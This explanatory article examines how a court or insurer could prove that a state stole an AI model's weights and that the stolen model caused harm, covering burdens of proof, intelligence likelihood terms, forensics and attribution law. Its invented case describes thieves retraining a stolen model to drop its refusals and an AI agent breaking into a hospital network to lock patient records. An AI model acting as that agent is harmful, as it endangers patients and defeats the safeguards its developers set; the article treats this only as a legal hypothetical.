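# Proving in court that a state stole an AI model's weights and that the stolen model caused a harm

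## What has to be proved, by whom, and how surely

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model gave useful answers. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model. If a foreign state copies them and an attacker later uses the model to injure someone, a court or an insurer may have to decide whether that state stole the weights and whether the harm came from that model. The two questions require different evidence and often different experts. The relevant law developed around older disputes over hacking, trade secrets, terrorism and war-risk insurance.

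### What a thief gets

Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the estimate RAND used, running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture, the layout into which the weights fit. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

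An ordinary customer never holds the weights. The customer sends a request to the developer's servers, where the model runs and returns an answer. The developer can log the account, the request and the answer, and can refuse the request or ban the account. A thief runs the copy on other machines, so the developer has no log of what it did, and the thief can retrain it to drop its refusals. Proving a case is difficult mainly because the best record of what the stolen model did is on computers that the thief or the thief's customers control.

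Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. It needs no access to the weights, so it leaves different evidence from weight theft. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* describes how, by Anthropic's account, three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic could study this traffic because it all passed through the company's own systems. A direct comparison of weights would not reveal a distilled model as a copy, because its weights are different from the original's. Weights that a developer keeps secret fit the usual idea of a trade secret fairly well, but the article calls it a novel question whether answers extracted in bulk qualify.

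Press coverage often calls both distillation and the copying of weights theft, and the confusion matters most when a government makes the accusation. In September 2026 the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA in releasing an advisory on distillation by China-based companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and quotes the agencies' view that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the allegations. Even if the advisory is accurate, it concerns models' answers, not their weights. Government awareness is also not enough for state attribution, which is a finding that a state carried out, directed or authorised the act.

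### The public record to December 2026

News coverage up to 5 December 2026 appears to contain no confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the leading edge of its time). RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Nobody has shown that a state was involved in either leak. Meta had already given copies to outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee.

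The nearest thing to a state case is the prosecution of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco (Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 13 October 2026). OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television. The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quoted OpenAI as saying it then had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

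Prosecutors alleged a link to a state later, when they asked a judge to keep the engineer in custody, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reported that they also alleged a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia. By late October investigators were considering an economic espionage charge but had not filed one, and EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reported no completed transfer of information. In November, Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reported a further allegation that the engineer had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential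 files.

OpenAI made its statement before that last allegation, and having no indications of a theft is weaker than having established that nothing was taken. Still, the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, far too much data to copy with a camera. So far, the public has an untested accusation of state-backed spying on an AI developer, but no allegation that weights were taken.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a state would have good reason to keep a theft quiet, because admitting it would damage its diplomatic relations and the developer could easily recognise its own model if the thief offered it to the public. The developer could, for example, train the model to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. Banerjee's reasoning seems right, though the post is one analyst's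 quick sketch of motives and contains no evidence of what any state has done.

### An invented case

There is no real case to follow, so this section uses a hypothetical one. A US developer trains a model and uses it only internally. Its security staff discover that someone has copied the weights to rented servers abroad. US officials later publicly blame a foreign intelligence service but release little of their evidence.

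Fourteen months after the theft, an AI agent (a model that can use software tools to act on computers by itself) breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient who needed treatment within the hour suffers lasting injury. Investigators recover some of the agent's commands and written output from the hospital's servers. They find no weights, because the model was running elsewhere. A company abroad is selling access to a model that looks to the developer very much like the one it lost.

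Most of this fits the motives Banerjee describes. An unreleased model is worth more to a rival state than one anybody can rent, particularly if it speeds up the state's own AI research. The state can also strip out the safeguards. The foreign company's role is less likely, since selling access to the copy exposes it to testing. The case includes the company because a developer might well find it easier to sue than a government.

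### The five links

The patient's full story, from the developer's servers to the injury, has five parts:

1. The theft: someone took the developer's weights.
2. State attribution: a particular state carried out, directed or authorised the taking.
3. Model provenance: the model in the attack is a copy of the stolen one, or someone made it by modifying such a copy.
4. Use: that model did the work in this attack, and not some other model the attacker also had.
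5. But-for causation: the harm would not have happened without it.

The fourteen-month gap makes two of these harder to prove. The first is but-for causation. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security, and their makers have released some of them for anyone to download. By the time of the attack, the attacker might have done just as well with a model that nobody had stolen. The second is who carried out the attack, because the weights may have changed hands. Proving that a state took them doesn't prove that the same state attacked the hospital, and a claimant who wants to hold the state liable for the injury must also connect it to the attack.

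### Who must prove which link

The party with the burden of proof on a point must prove it or lose on that point. Who carries the burden depends on who is suing whom.

| Dispute | Theft | State attribution | Provenance | Use | But-for causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim sues developer for poor security | Victim | No one; developer may try | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| Developer sues the state over the theft | Developer | Developer | No one | No one | Developer, for its own loss |
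| Victim sues the state | Victim | Victim | Victim | Victim | Victim |
| Developer sues a company running the copy | Developer | No one; may help | Developer | No one | Developer, for its own loss |
| Insurer refuses a claim as a state attack | Depends on the policy | Insurer | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | Policyholder, for a covered loss |

The patient would sue the developer for negligence. Whether a developer owes strangers a duty to guard its weights is an open legal question, and courts are wary of making one party pay for another's crime. If the duty exists, the patient can win without knowing who stole the weights, because whether the security was careless doesn't depend on who got through it.

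The developer may want to blame a government for the theft. RAND judged in 2024 that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible". A developer that can show it faced such an attacker will argue that it took reasonable care, that better care would not have prevented the theft, and that the state's crime was a superseding cause, meaning one that relieves the developer of liability.

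The patient will answer that the developer foresaw the theft, and there is some evidence for this. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which may stop criminals but could fail against skilled state hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. But Faisal also writes that Anthropic, in its own risk report of August 2026, treated state attackers with novel methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards and said that no frontier developer met that bar.

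In court the company's own report would count for far more than a newspaper's account of what two unnamed people said. The report shows that the company foresaw the risk, which helps a plaintiff, but it also suggests that nobody in the industry was doing better, which helps a defendant. The industry's practice wouldn't settle the matter, because American judges have accepted since the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, that a whole industry can be careless.

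Anyone who sues the state must prove state attribution. A developer suing over the theft needs to prove nothing further except its own loss. The patient must prove all five links, plus the state's responsibility for the attack itself. Both must first fit an exception to the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which otherwise shields foreign states from US courts. The exception for personal injury and property damage is narrow. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it applies only if the entire wrong happens in the United States, and so rejected a US resident's suit accusing Ethiopia of infecting a home computer with spyware from abroad. A state whose hackers worked from its own capital would probably get the same protection. The claim might be stronger if a bribed employee copied the files in California.

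The developer's most likely claim against the company that sells access to the copy is trade-secret misappropriation. A company is liable under federal law if it acquires or uses a secret that it knows, or has reason to know, someone obtained improperly. The developer therefore has to prove that the weights were stolen, that the company's model came from them, and that the company knew or had reason to know of the theft. The developer can leave the state out of the case, although evidence that the files came from an intelligence service would help considerably in proving what the company knew.

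In an insurance dispute, the policyholder must first show a loss of the kind the policy covers. The burden then shifts to the insurer, which must prove that any exclusion it relies on for state-backed attacks applies. The policy's wording determines which act the insurer must link to a state. If the hospital is claiming, that will usually be the attack on the hospital, so evidence about the earlier theft of the weights may not be enough.

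### How sure the court must be

In most civil claims, the claimant must prove a point by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. English courts call this standard the balance of probabilities. If the evidence leaves the judge at exactly fifty-fifty, the side with the burden of proof loses.

Some civil issues require clear and convincing evidence, which the US Supreme Court described in *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984) as evidence that makes a contention "highly probable". Many US states require it for fraud or punitive damages, so a patient who accuses the developer of recklessness could face that standard on that part of the claim. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which must leave the jurors firmly convinced of guilt. Courts have not fixed percentages for either standard. A jury that thought it 70 percent likely that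 a state stole the weights would find this proved in an ordinary civil case, would probably hesitate under the clear and convincing standard, and ought to acquit in a criminal case. An employee's acquittal would therefore do little harm to a later civil suit, while a conviction would help it considerably.

None of these standards demands certainty. Engineers may want to trace an attack to its source beyond any doubt, but courts need only enough evidence to hold someone responsible, and they accept circumstantial evidence if it is strong enough when taken together. In *The Law of Attribution*, a 2018 note from Yale Law School, Tran argues that large state attacks usually leave enough such evidence, relying on the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and the hacks of Sony and the Democratic National Committee. All of those attacks had visible effects, however, and Tran sets cyber-espionage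 aside as a separate problem. Someone who quietly copies a set of files may leave much less evidence.

Suppose each of the four links that the patient must prove against the developer is 80 percent likely, independently of the others. The chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. American juries generally decide a claim element by element, so the patient could win even though the whole story is more likely false than true. Evidence scholars have argued for decades over whether this is a flaw in the law.

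When a foreign state ignores the lawsuit, as states often do, section 1608(e) of title 28 of the US Code still requires the claimant to establish the claim "by evidence satisfactory to the court". In an ordinary case, a defendant who fails to appear loses by default, and the court largely takes the claimant's factual allegations as true. The US government has the same protection as a foreign state when it defaults.

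Judges have a lot of room to decide what evidence is enough for a default judgment against a state. In *Han Kim v. Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2014), the family of a pastor abducted by North Korean agents had no eyewitness to his torture or death, and the trial judge refused to enter a default judgment. The appeals court in Washington reversed, relying on a South Korean court's conviction of one of the abductors and on expert testimony about how the regime treats such prisoners. It reasoned that requiring direct evidence would reward a state for hiding what it had done. The same reasoning could apply to a state that keeps stolen weights on its own machines. But *Han Kim* arose under an exception that removes immunity from state sponsors of terrorism, which Congress wrote to help victims, and judges may be less generous to a developer suing over lost property. A default judgment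 is also a poor test of attribution, because nobody cross-examines the claimant's experts.

### Getting evidence before the court

These standards apply to all the admitted evidence taken together. The judge decides earlier whether to admit each item. To be relevant, an item need only make some fact that matters to the case a little more or less probable; it need not prove the case by itself. Other rules are stricter. The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside the hearing, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever calls an expert to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on reliable methods.

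That last test is easy to confuse with the preponderance standard because the two sound so alike. A judge who finds a technique for comparing models reliable enough under Rule 702 has decided only that the jury may hear about it. The jury can still find provenance unproved after listening to the expert. Conversely, a classified file might persuade anyone who read it that a particular intelligence service took the weights, but the jury might never see any of it.

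## What intelligence agencies mean by likelihood and confidence

In the invented case, the best evidence of who took the weights may be a public statement by US officials. They might write that a foreign intelligence service "very likely" copied the files, or that they have "high confidence" it did. Intelligence analysts give these two phrases different technical meanings.

### Two scales

The main rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of seven terms:

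| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The whole "likely" band lies above 50 percent, so it is tempting to conclude that anything an agency calls likely meets the preponderance standard.

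Analytic confidence depends on how much source material the analyst has, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Suppose two analysts each think it 70 percent likely that a particular intelligence service took the weights. One has intercepted messages and server logs that agree with each other, while the other has a single informant who heard the story from a colleague. Both can write "likely", but the first should report much higher confidence.

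ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. If they wrote "we have high confidence that the service likely did it", many readers would think the service almost certainly did it, when the analysts might have meant that there was a 60 percent chance and that good evidence supported that estimate.

The directive mentions "high confidence" only as an example and defines no confidence levels, although practitioners often credit it with three, as *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* (Garzoni, 2024) does. The best-known definitions come from the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments. According to its 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible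 and plausible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources. The Council added that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong.

Other agencies have used other criteria. A National Intelligence University paper, finished in 2019 and released by ODNI in 2024, found that all of them put most weight on the quality of sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be feeding them false information. The paper also noted an apparent habit of rating most products "moderate".

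They also pointed out that the two scales are not fully independent. An analyst can sensibly write that one country will probably invade another and report moderate confidence. But it makes no sense to write that the country will almost certainly invade and report low confidence, because nobody with such poor evidence should be nearly certain. A confidence level therefore limits how extreme the likelihood can reasonably be, but a reader can't work out the likelihood from it.

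### The 2018 guide to cyber attribution

ODNI published a guide in September 2018 that is closer to a litigant's problem, because it deals with who carried out an attack that has already happened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025), which summarises the guide for members of Congress, investigators look at five kinds of indicator:

- Tradecraft: the techniques and procedures the attacker used.
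- Malware: the malicious software involved.
- Infrastructure: the servers and other systems from which the attacker worked.
- Intent: why the attacker would have chosen this victim.
- External sources: reports by security companies, researchers and journalists.

They then test their explanation against competing ones. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) quotes ODNI's observation that almost all successful attributions have depended on "attackers' operational security errors". A first-rate intelligence service that steals a developer's weights may make few such errors and leave too little evidence for a confident attribution.

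The guide also has its own confidence levels, which are worded much like legal standards. According to the Congressional Research Service, high confidence means investigators believe "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the named party is responsible, with no viable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is "clear and convincing" but alternatives are possible. Low confidence means the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps.

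The guide's conversion of confidence levels into standards of proof fits badly with the Council's definitions, though it looks official and a claimant's lawyer would certainly want to show it to the judge. The Council would rate credible but insufficiently corroborated information as moderate, and most judges would not call such information clear and convincing. If analysts do rate most of their work "moderate", a literal reading of the guide would also mean that most intelligence products amount to clear and convincing evidence, which is hard to believe. A lawyer who reads "moderate confidence" in a government statement needs to find out whose definition its writers used.

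### The same words with different numbers

Analysts usually express uncertainty in words, as Dhami (2018) notes, and people in general seem to prefer words to numbers. Readers then assign their own probabilities to the words. The classic example is a 1951 US estimate that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior member of the office that produced it, had meant odds of about 65 percent. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

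Agencies have also changed their own usage. In *Write Right* (2005), an item in the internal NSA newsletter SIDtoday, a reader asked whether "possible" and "probable" still meant 20 and 80 percent. The answer was that reporters should use such terms in any way they found comfortable and could defend. Under the current directive, "probable" can mean as little as 55 percent.

Legal standards are no more precise. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), the trial judge, Jack Weinstein, asked the other judges of the federal court in Brooklyn what percentages they attached to the standards of proof. Those who gave figures put a preponderance of the evidence just above 50 percent. Their figures ranged from about 60 to 75 percent for clear and convincing evidence, and from 76 to 95 percent for proof beyond reasonable doubt. These were a handful of judges in one courthouse almost fifty years ago, so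 the exact numbers matter less than the spread, which means that one judge would apparently have convicted on a probability at which another would have acquitted.

Jurors may not distinguish the standards very well either. In experiments that the psychologists Kagehiro and Stanton published in 1985, mock jurors heard the three standards in the usual legal language or as probabilities of 51, 71 and 91 percent. Stricter standards led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs only when jurors heard the standards as probabilities.

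Courts and intelligence agencies can mean different things by the same words. The Supreme Court has explained clear and convincing evidence as "highly probable". Intelligence analysts may use that phrase only for probabilities of 80 percent or more, which is higher than the Brooklyn judges' figures for the standard. A judge who agreed with the Brooklyn judges could find a theft proved by clear and convincing evidence at 70 percent, but an analyst who gave the same probability would have to call the theft only "likely".

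### Why a better table wouldn't help

Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, a judgment of "likely" could still rest on too little evidence for a court. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a driver in Massachusetts said that a bus had forced her off the road at night. She couldn't identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run a bus route on that street. The state's highest court held that even if the mathematics somewhat favoured her, that was not enough. An agency might similarly judge that a country likely took a set of weights, on the grounds that it had the motive and the skill and was behind most earlier thefts of the kind. That estimate could be sensible, and useful to a developer deciding how to protect its next model, but many judges would still want some evidence about this particular theft.

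Agencies also work from different material than courts do. An analyst can rely on an intercepted call or an informant whose name will never be public, and doesn't have to give the accused government a chance to reply. The analyst may know far more than the court ever will, so the agency's "likely" may be better founded than the claimant's whole case, but nobody acting for the accused has tested it. ODNI requires analysts to consider alternative explanations and acknowledge contrary information. This is a real safeguard, though a colleague has less reason to find flaws in the assessment than an opposing lawyer does.

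The most basic difference between an agency's judgment and a court's is its purpose. An agency advises people who have to decide what to do, and the probability that justifies acting depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting. If there is a 30 percent chance that an engineer is copying weights for a foreign service, the developer should suspend the engineer's access today, but no court should hold the engineer liable on that basis. ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* summarises a proposal, from a paper for NATO's cyber-defence centre in Tallinn, that states should need stronger proof of who attacked them as their response becomes more severe, with a preponderance of the evidence required for countermeasures and clear and convincing evidence for self-defence. A civil court has to decide whether the defendant is liable, and it can't adjust the standard of proof to the size of the damages.

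Garzoni, a former FBI cyber official, writes that turning intelligence judgments into judicial proof for an indictment is "no easy task". Prosecutors who do it have to assemble evidence they can use in public, rather than simply translate "high confidence" into a level of legal proof.

### The case for accepting "very likely"

Some officials say governments set a very high bar for publicly blaming another state. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that when the White House publicly blames a country, as it did over the attack on Sony Pictures, "that's 100 percent" confidence, according to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, records that Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs told its parliament in 2021 that officials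 there tried to get as close as possible to proof beyond reasonable doubt. A government that wrongly accuses another state by name risks a diplomatic row and some embarrassment, so it has good reason to be careful.

There is a sound argument that a well-supported intelligence assessment should be enough to prove the theft in a civil court. If analysts have good sources, have seriously considered other suspects and conclude that an intelligence service very likely took the weights, they mean a probability of at least 80 percent. A civil court requires just over 50 percent. A judge who could read the whole file would presumably agree with the analysts, and it seems perverse to treat the theft as unproved only because they used a different vocabulary.

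The argument works if the agency has judged the same point the claimant must prove, and if the court can see enough of the basis for that judgment to know that it is good. Public statements often don't show enough of it. The think tank counted 164 cases between May 2014 and May 2023 in which the United States, Germany, Australia or Japan publicly attributed a cyber operation, and found that only some of the statements mentioned evidence or gave a likelihood.

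Governments can also describe the same incident with different degrees of certainty. After the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, six governments coordinated statements blaming North Korea. Eichensehr records that Britain reported an assessment that North Korean actors were "highly likely" to be behind it, while Australia wrote "we confirm". A court reading only the Australian statement would think the attribution more certain than a court reading only the British one.

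A confident judgment can also be wrong. In October 2002 the US agencies reported with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and they were mistaken. Attributing a cyberattack is a different kind of question, and one failure doesn't show how often such attributions are wrong. Accused states rarely confess, so it is hard to check the attributions and calculate an error rate. A court should give a well-explained judgment of "very likely" a good deal of weight, if it is admissible at all, and give a bare accusation much less.

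### The advisory of September 2026

It matters exactly which point the agencies have judged likely. In their recent advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A second passage reads "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In both, "likely" applies to what the government knew, and the agencies give no confidence level for either judgment.

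If "likely" is used as Directive 203 defines it, the agencies think there is a 55 to 80 percent chance that the government knew. It is uncertain whether that definition applies, because CISA is not an intelligence agency and a public warning to companies may not be the kind of analysis the directive governs. A lawyer would have to ask the agencies what they meant by the word.

Knowing about a campaign is also much less than directing it. The German study uses a scale, devised by the security scholar Jason Healey, that runs from attacks a state prohibits, through those it ignores, encourages or orders, to those it carries out itself. A government that knew about the distillation and did nothing would belong near the lower end. A government can't direct something it doesn't know about, so direction can't be more likely than awareness. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the government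 knew, and a 50 percent chance that it directed the campaign if it knew. The chance of direction is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent, and a claimant who has to prove that direction is more likely than not would lose. The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, but with awareness at 70 percent it would have to be above about 71 percent for the claimant to win, and the claimant would need other evidence to show that.

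US agencies have made the stronger accusation before. In October 2016 they announced that they were "confident that the Russian Government directed" the theft of emails from American political organisations, and that only Russia's most senior officials could have authorised it. The agencies presumably chose the word "awareness" deliberately in 2026. They may have had no good evidence of state direction, or they may have had some and preferred not to reveal it, and a court has no way to tell which. News readers could easily miss the distinction. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names China rather than the six companies.

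The advisory provides almost no evidence that anyone stole weights. The agencies say the companies worked from answers obtained through ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and a grey market of resellers. A defence lawyer might even cite the advisory as evidence against theft, since a company that already had Claude's weights could generate as many answers as it liked on its own machines. That argument would be weak at best, because a state could hold stolen weights without sharing them with the companies.

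A cross-examiner would also look at the dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. Several of the American models did not exist publicly until later, and there is a similar problem with MiniMax:

| Chinese model | Period of distillation given | American model listed | Public release of American model |
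|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 and V3 | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| MiniMax M2 | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 |

DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Both companies later released updated versions with similar names, such as DeepSeek's V3.2 and MiniMax's M2.1, and the agencies may have grouped these with the originals. That could explain how answers from later American models got into "V3" or "M2", but not how DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the middle of 2025.

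The lists also have smaller oddities. The DeepSeek list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are probably errors for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so using it would not have required the unauthorised access the agencies complain about elsewhere.

These look like mistakes in compiling the lists, and they hardly show that the distillation didn't happen. Anthropic's own account of the traffic on its systems is separate evidence that it did. But anyone can check a release date, so an opposing lawyer would use these errors to cast doubt on the claim about what Beijing knew, which nobody outside the government can check. The claimant would need the agencies' underlying records to respond.

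## Building the evidence that a state was behind the theft

A claimant who can't get the agencies' records has to build the case from the developer's own machines, the servers that received the weights, and anything the thieves revealed by mistake. Investigators generally identify the machines involved first, then the people who used them, and then whoever those people worked for. The evidence tends to get weaker at each step, and all of it depends on what the developer saved in the first few days.

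### Saving the evidence

The security staff who discover the theft will want to lock the thief out and rebuild the affected servers, which would destroy much of the evidence of how the thief got in. Investigators start by copying whatever will vanish soonest, such as the contents of memory, the list of open network connections and temporary cloud machines. Next they copy the logs, because many systems overwrite them after a few weeks. Then they make disk images, exact copies of whole disks.

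For each copy, the investigator computes a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data. If the copy in court has the same hash that the investigator recorded when making it, it almost certainly hasn't been changed since. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(14) lets a qualified person certify the match in writing instead of testifying about it. The developer should also keep a custody record of who held each item, when, and what they did with it.

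A matching hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate when it was copied, because an intruder with administrator access could have edited it earlier. Logs that a server immediately sends to a separate, locked system are therefore much better evidence than logs it stores itself.

For stolen weights, the most useful records show which account read the files, which service decrypted them, how much data left the network and where it went. A transfer of several terabytes is hard to hide from network records, even if the thief wiped the server afterwards. The developer should also seal a copy of the exact version the thief took, because anyone who later tests a suspect model will need it for comparison.

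Preserving the data on the rented servers abroad is more urgent, since the hosting company may wipe them for its next customer. American prosecutors can require a US provider to keep its records for 90 days while they seek a court order. A private company can only ask a provider to keep them, and getting a foreign court to compel a foreign host can take months.

The developer could also be liable itself. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence. If the company destroys evidence so that the other side can't use it, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to the company. The developer also can't count on keeping its investigators' findings private. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that the security company Mandiant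 had written about the bank's data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. So the injured patient's lawyers may well get to read what the developer's investigators write about its security.

### From the machines to the people

Suppose the logs lead to a rented server in the Netherlands. The hosting company has the customer's name, a payment record and the internet address from which the customer logged in. The name is probably false, and the address probably belongs to another rented machine or a stranger's hacked router. The server is still useful if the thieves used it in several break-ins, because investigators can then combine what they know about each one.

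But hackers also steal from each other. In October 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had taken over an Iranian hacking group's servers and used them for its own spying. An investigator who traced that spying only as far as the servers would have blamed Iran.

Malicious code can link a theft to earlier ones if it shares unusual passages or encryption keys with the code used in them. Suppose only three states could have stolen the weights, each is equally likely, and one uses a certain tool four times as often as either of the others. Finding that tool raises the probability for that state from one in three to 4/(4+1+1), or two in three. This would satisfy the preponderance standard, but only if there is no fourth suspect and nobody planted the tool.

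Hackers can use tools that others developed, and they can forge evidence of who wrote their code. In 2017 someone leaked EternalBlue, a hacking tool developed by the NSA, and within months both North Korean and Russian hackers had used it. In February 2018 malicious code disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and one part of the file closely matched the work of a North Korean group. The Russian security company Kaspersky found that this part pointed to a different programming tool from the one the author had used, which showed that it was forged. US prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attack.

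Planting one clue is much easier than keeping a whole operation consistent with it. The best evidence is often something the thieves didn't know anyone could see, such as records on a server they thought was private. Investigators should also check whether their clues are independent. Security companies build on each other's reports, so ten reports that name the same country may all depend on one early guess.

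Hackers' working hours, holidays, reused nicknames and comments in their own language can help identify them. In 2013 Mandiant used clues like these to trace a long series of thefts to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai, and a US grand jury indicted five of the unit's officers the following year. But Beijing shares its time zone with Taipei, Singapore and Perth, and anyone can change the timestamps on a file. Hackers who work for a state also don't always act on its behalf. In 2019 the security company FireEye described a Chinese group, APT41, that spied for the state and also stole from video-game companies for its own profit, often at night.

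The choice of victim helps most in identifying the attacker when few groups would have wanted to attack that victim. Criminals, rival companies and many governments would like the weights of a frontier model, so motive does little to narrow the list of suspects.

If an employee took the weights, the developer may have much better evidence of who did it, such as door records, file-access logs, messages, travel records and bank payments. These can identify the thief with near certainty, but they may not link the theft to a state unless the employee had a handler and left some trace of their contact.

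### When a hacker's act is a state's act

The usual starting point is a set of articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its army and intelligence services, even when an officer exceeds orders. It is also responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control.

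Control is difficult to prove. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but that this did not make it responsible for all their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted looser, "overall" control of an organised armed group, but in 2007 the International Court declined to adopt that test for state responsibility. Under the stricter test, a claimant would need evidence connecting an intelligence service to this particular theft, not just evidence that the service pays a hacking company.

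The use of contractors can make it hard to prove that a state directed a theft. The US Treasury Department has sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a private security company that it accuses of employing "numerous known China-backed malicious cyber actors". An employee of such a company might steal weights on a ministry's orders or in the hope of selling them to one. If the ministry only bought the weights afterwards, it received stolen property but did not direct the theft. A state can also become responsible for an act by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own, though quietly using the weights would probably not count.

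State ownership of a company doesn't prove that the state was behind a theft either. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley on the prosecution of the Chinese steel group Pangang, cites an appeals court ruling that certain Chinese state-owned companies were not "instrumentalities" of the state and so had no immunity from prosecution. Such a ruling would help a claimant sue a company of that kind but would make it harder to hold the state responsible for what the company did.

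The international articles govern claims between states, but a national court will apply its own law. For instance, the US exception to immunity for personal injury and property damage requires that the state itself, or an official or employee acting within the scope of their job, committed the wrong. The claimant will still need much the same facts: who gave the orders, to whom, and when.

### The Google engineer

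The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how easily people confuse helping a state with working for one. Ding copied text from internal Google documents into the notes app on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents were about the chips and software Google uses to train its models.

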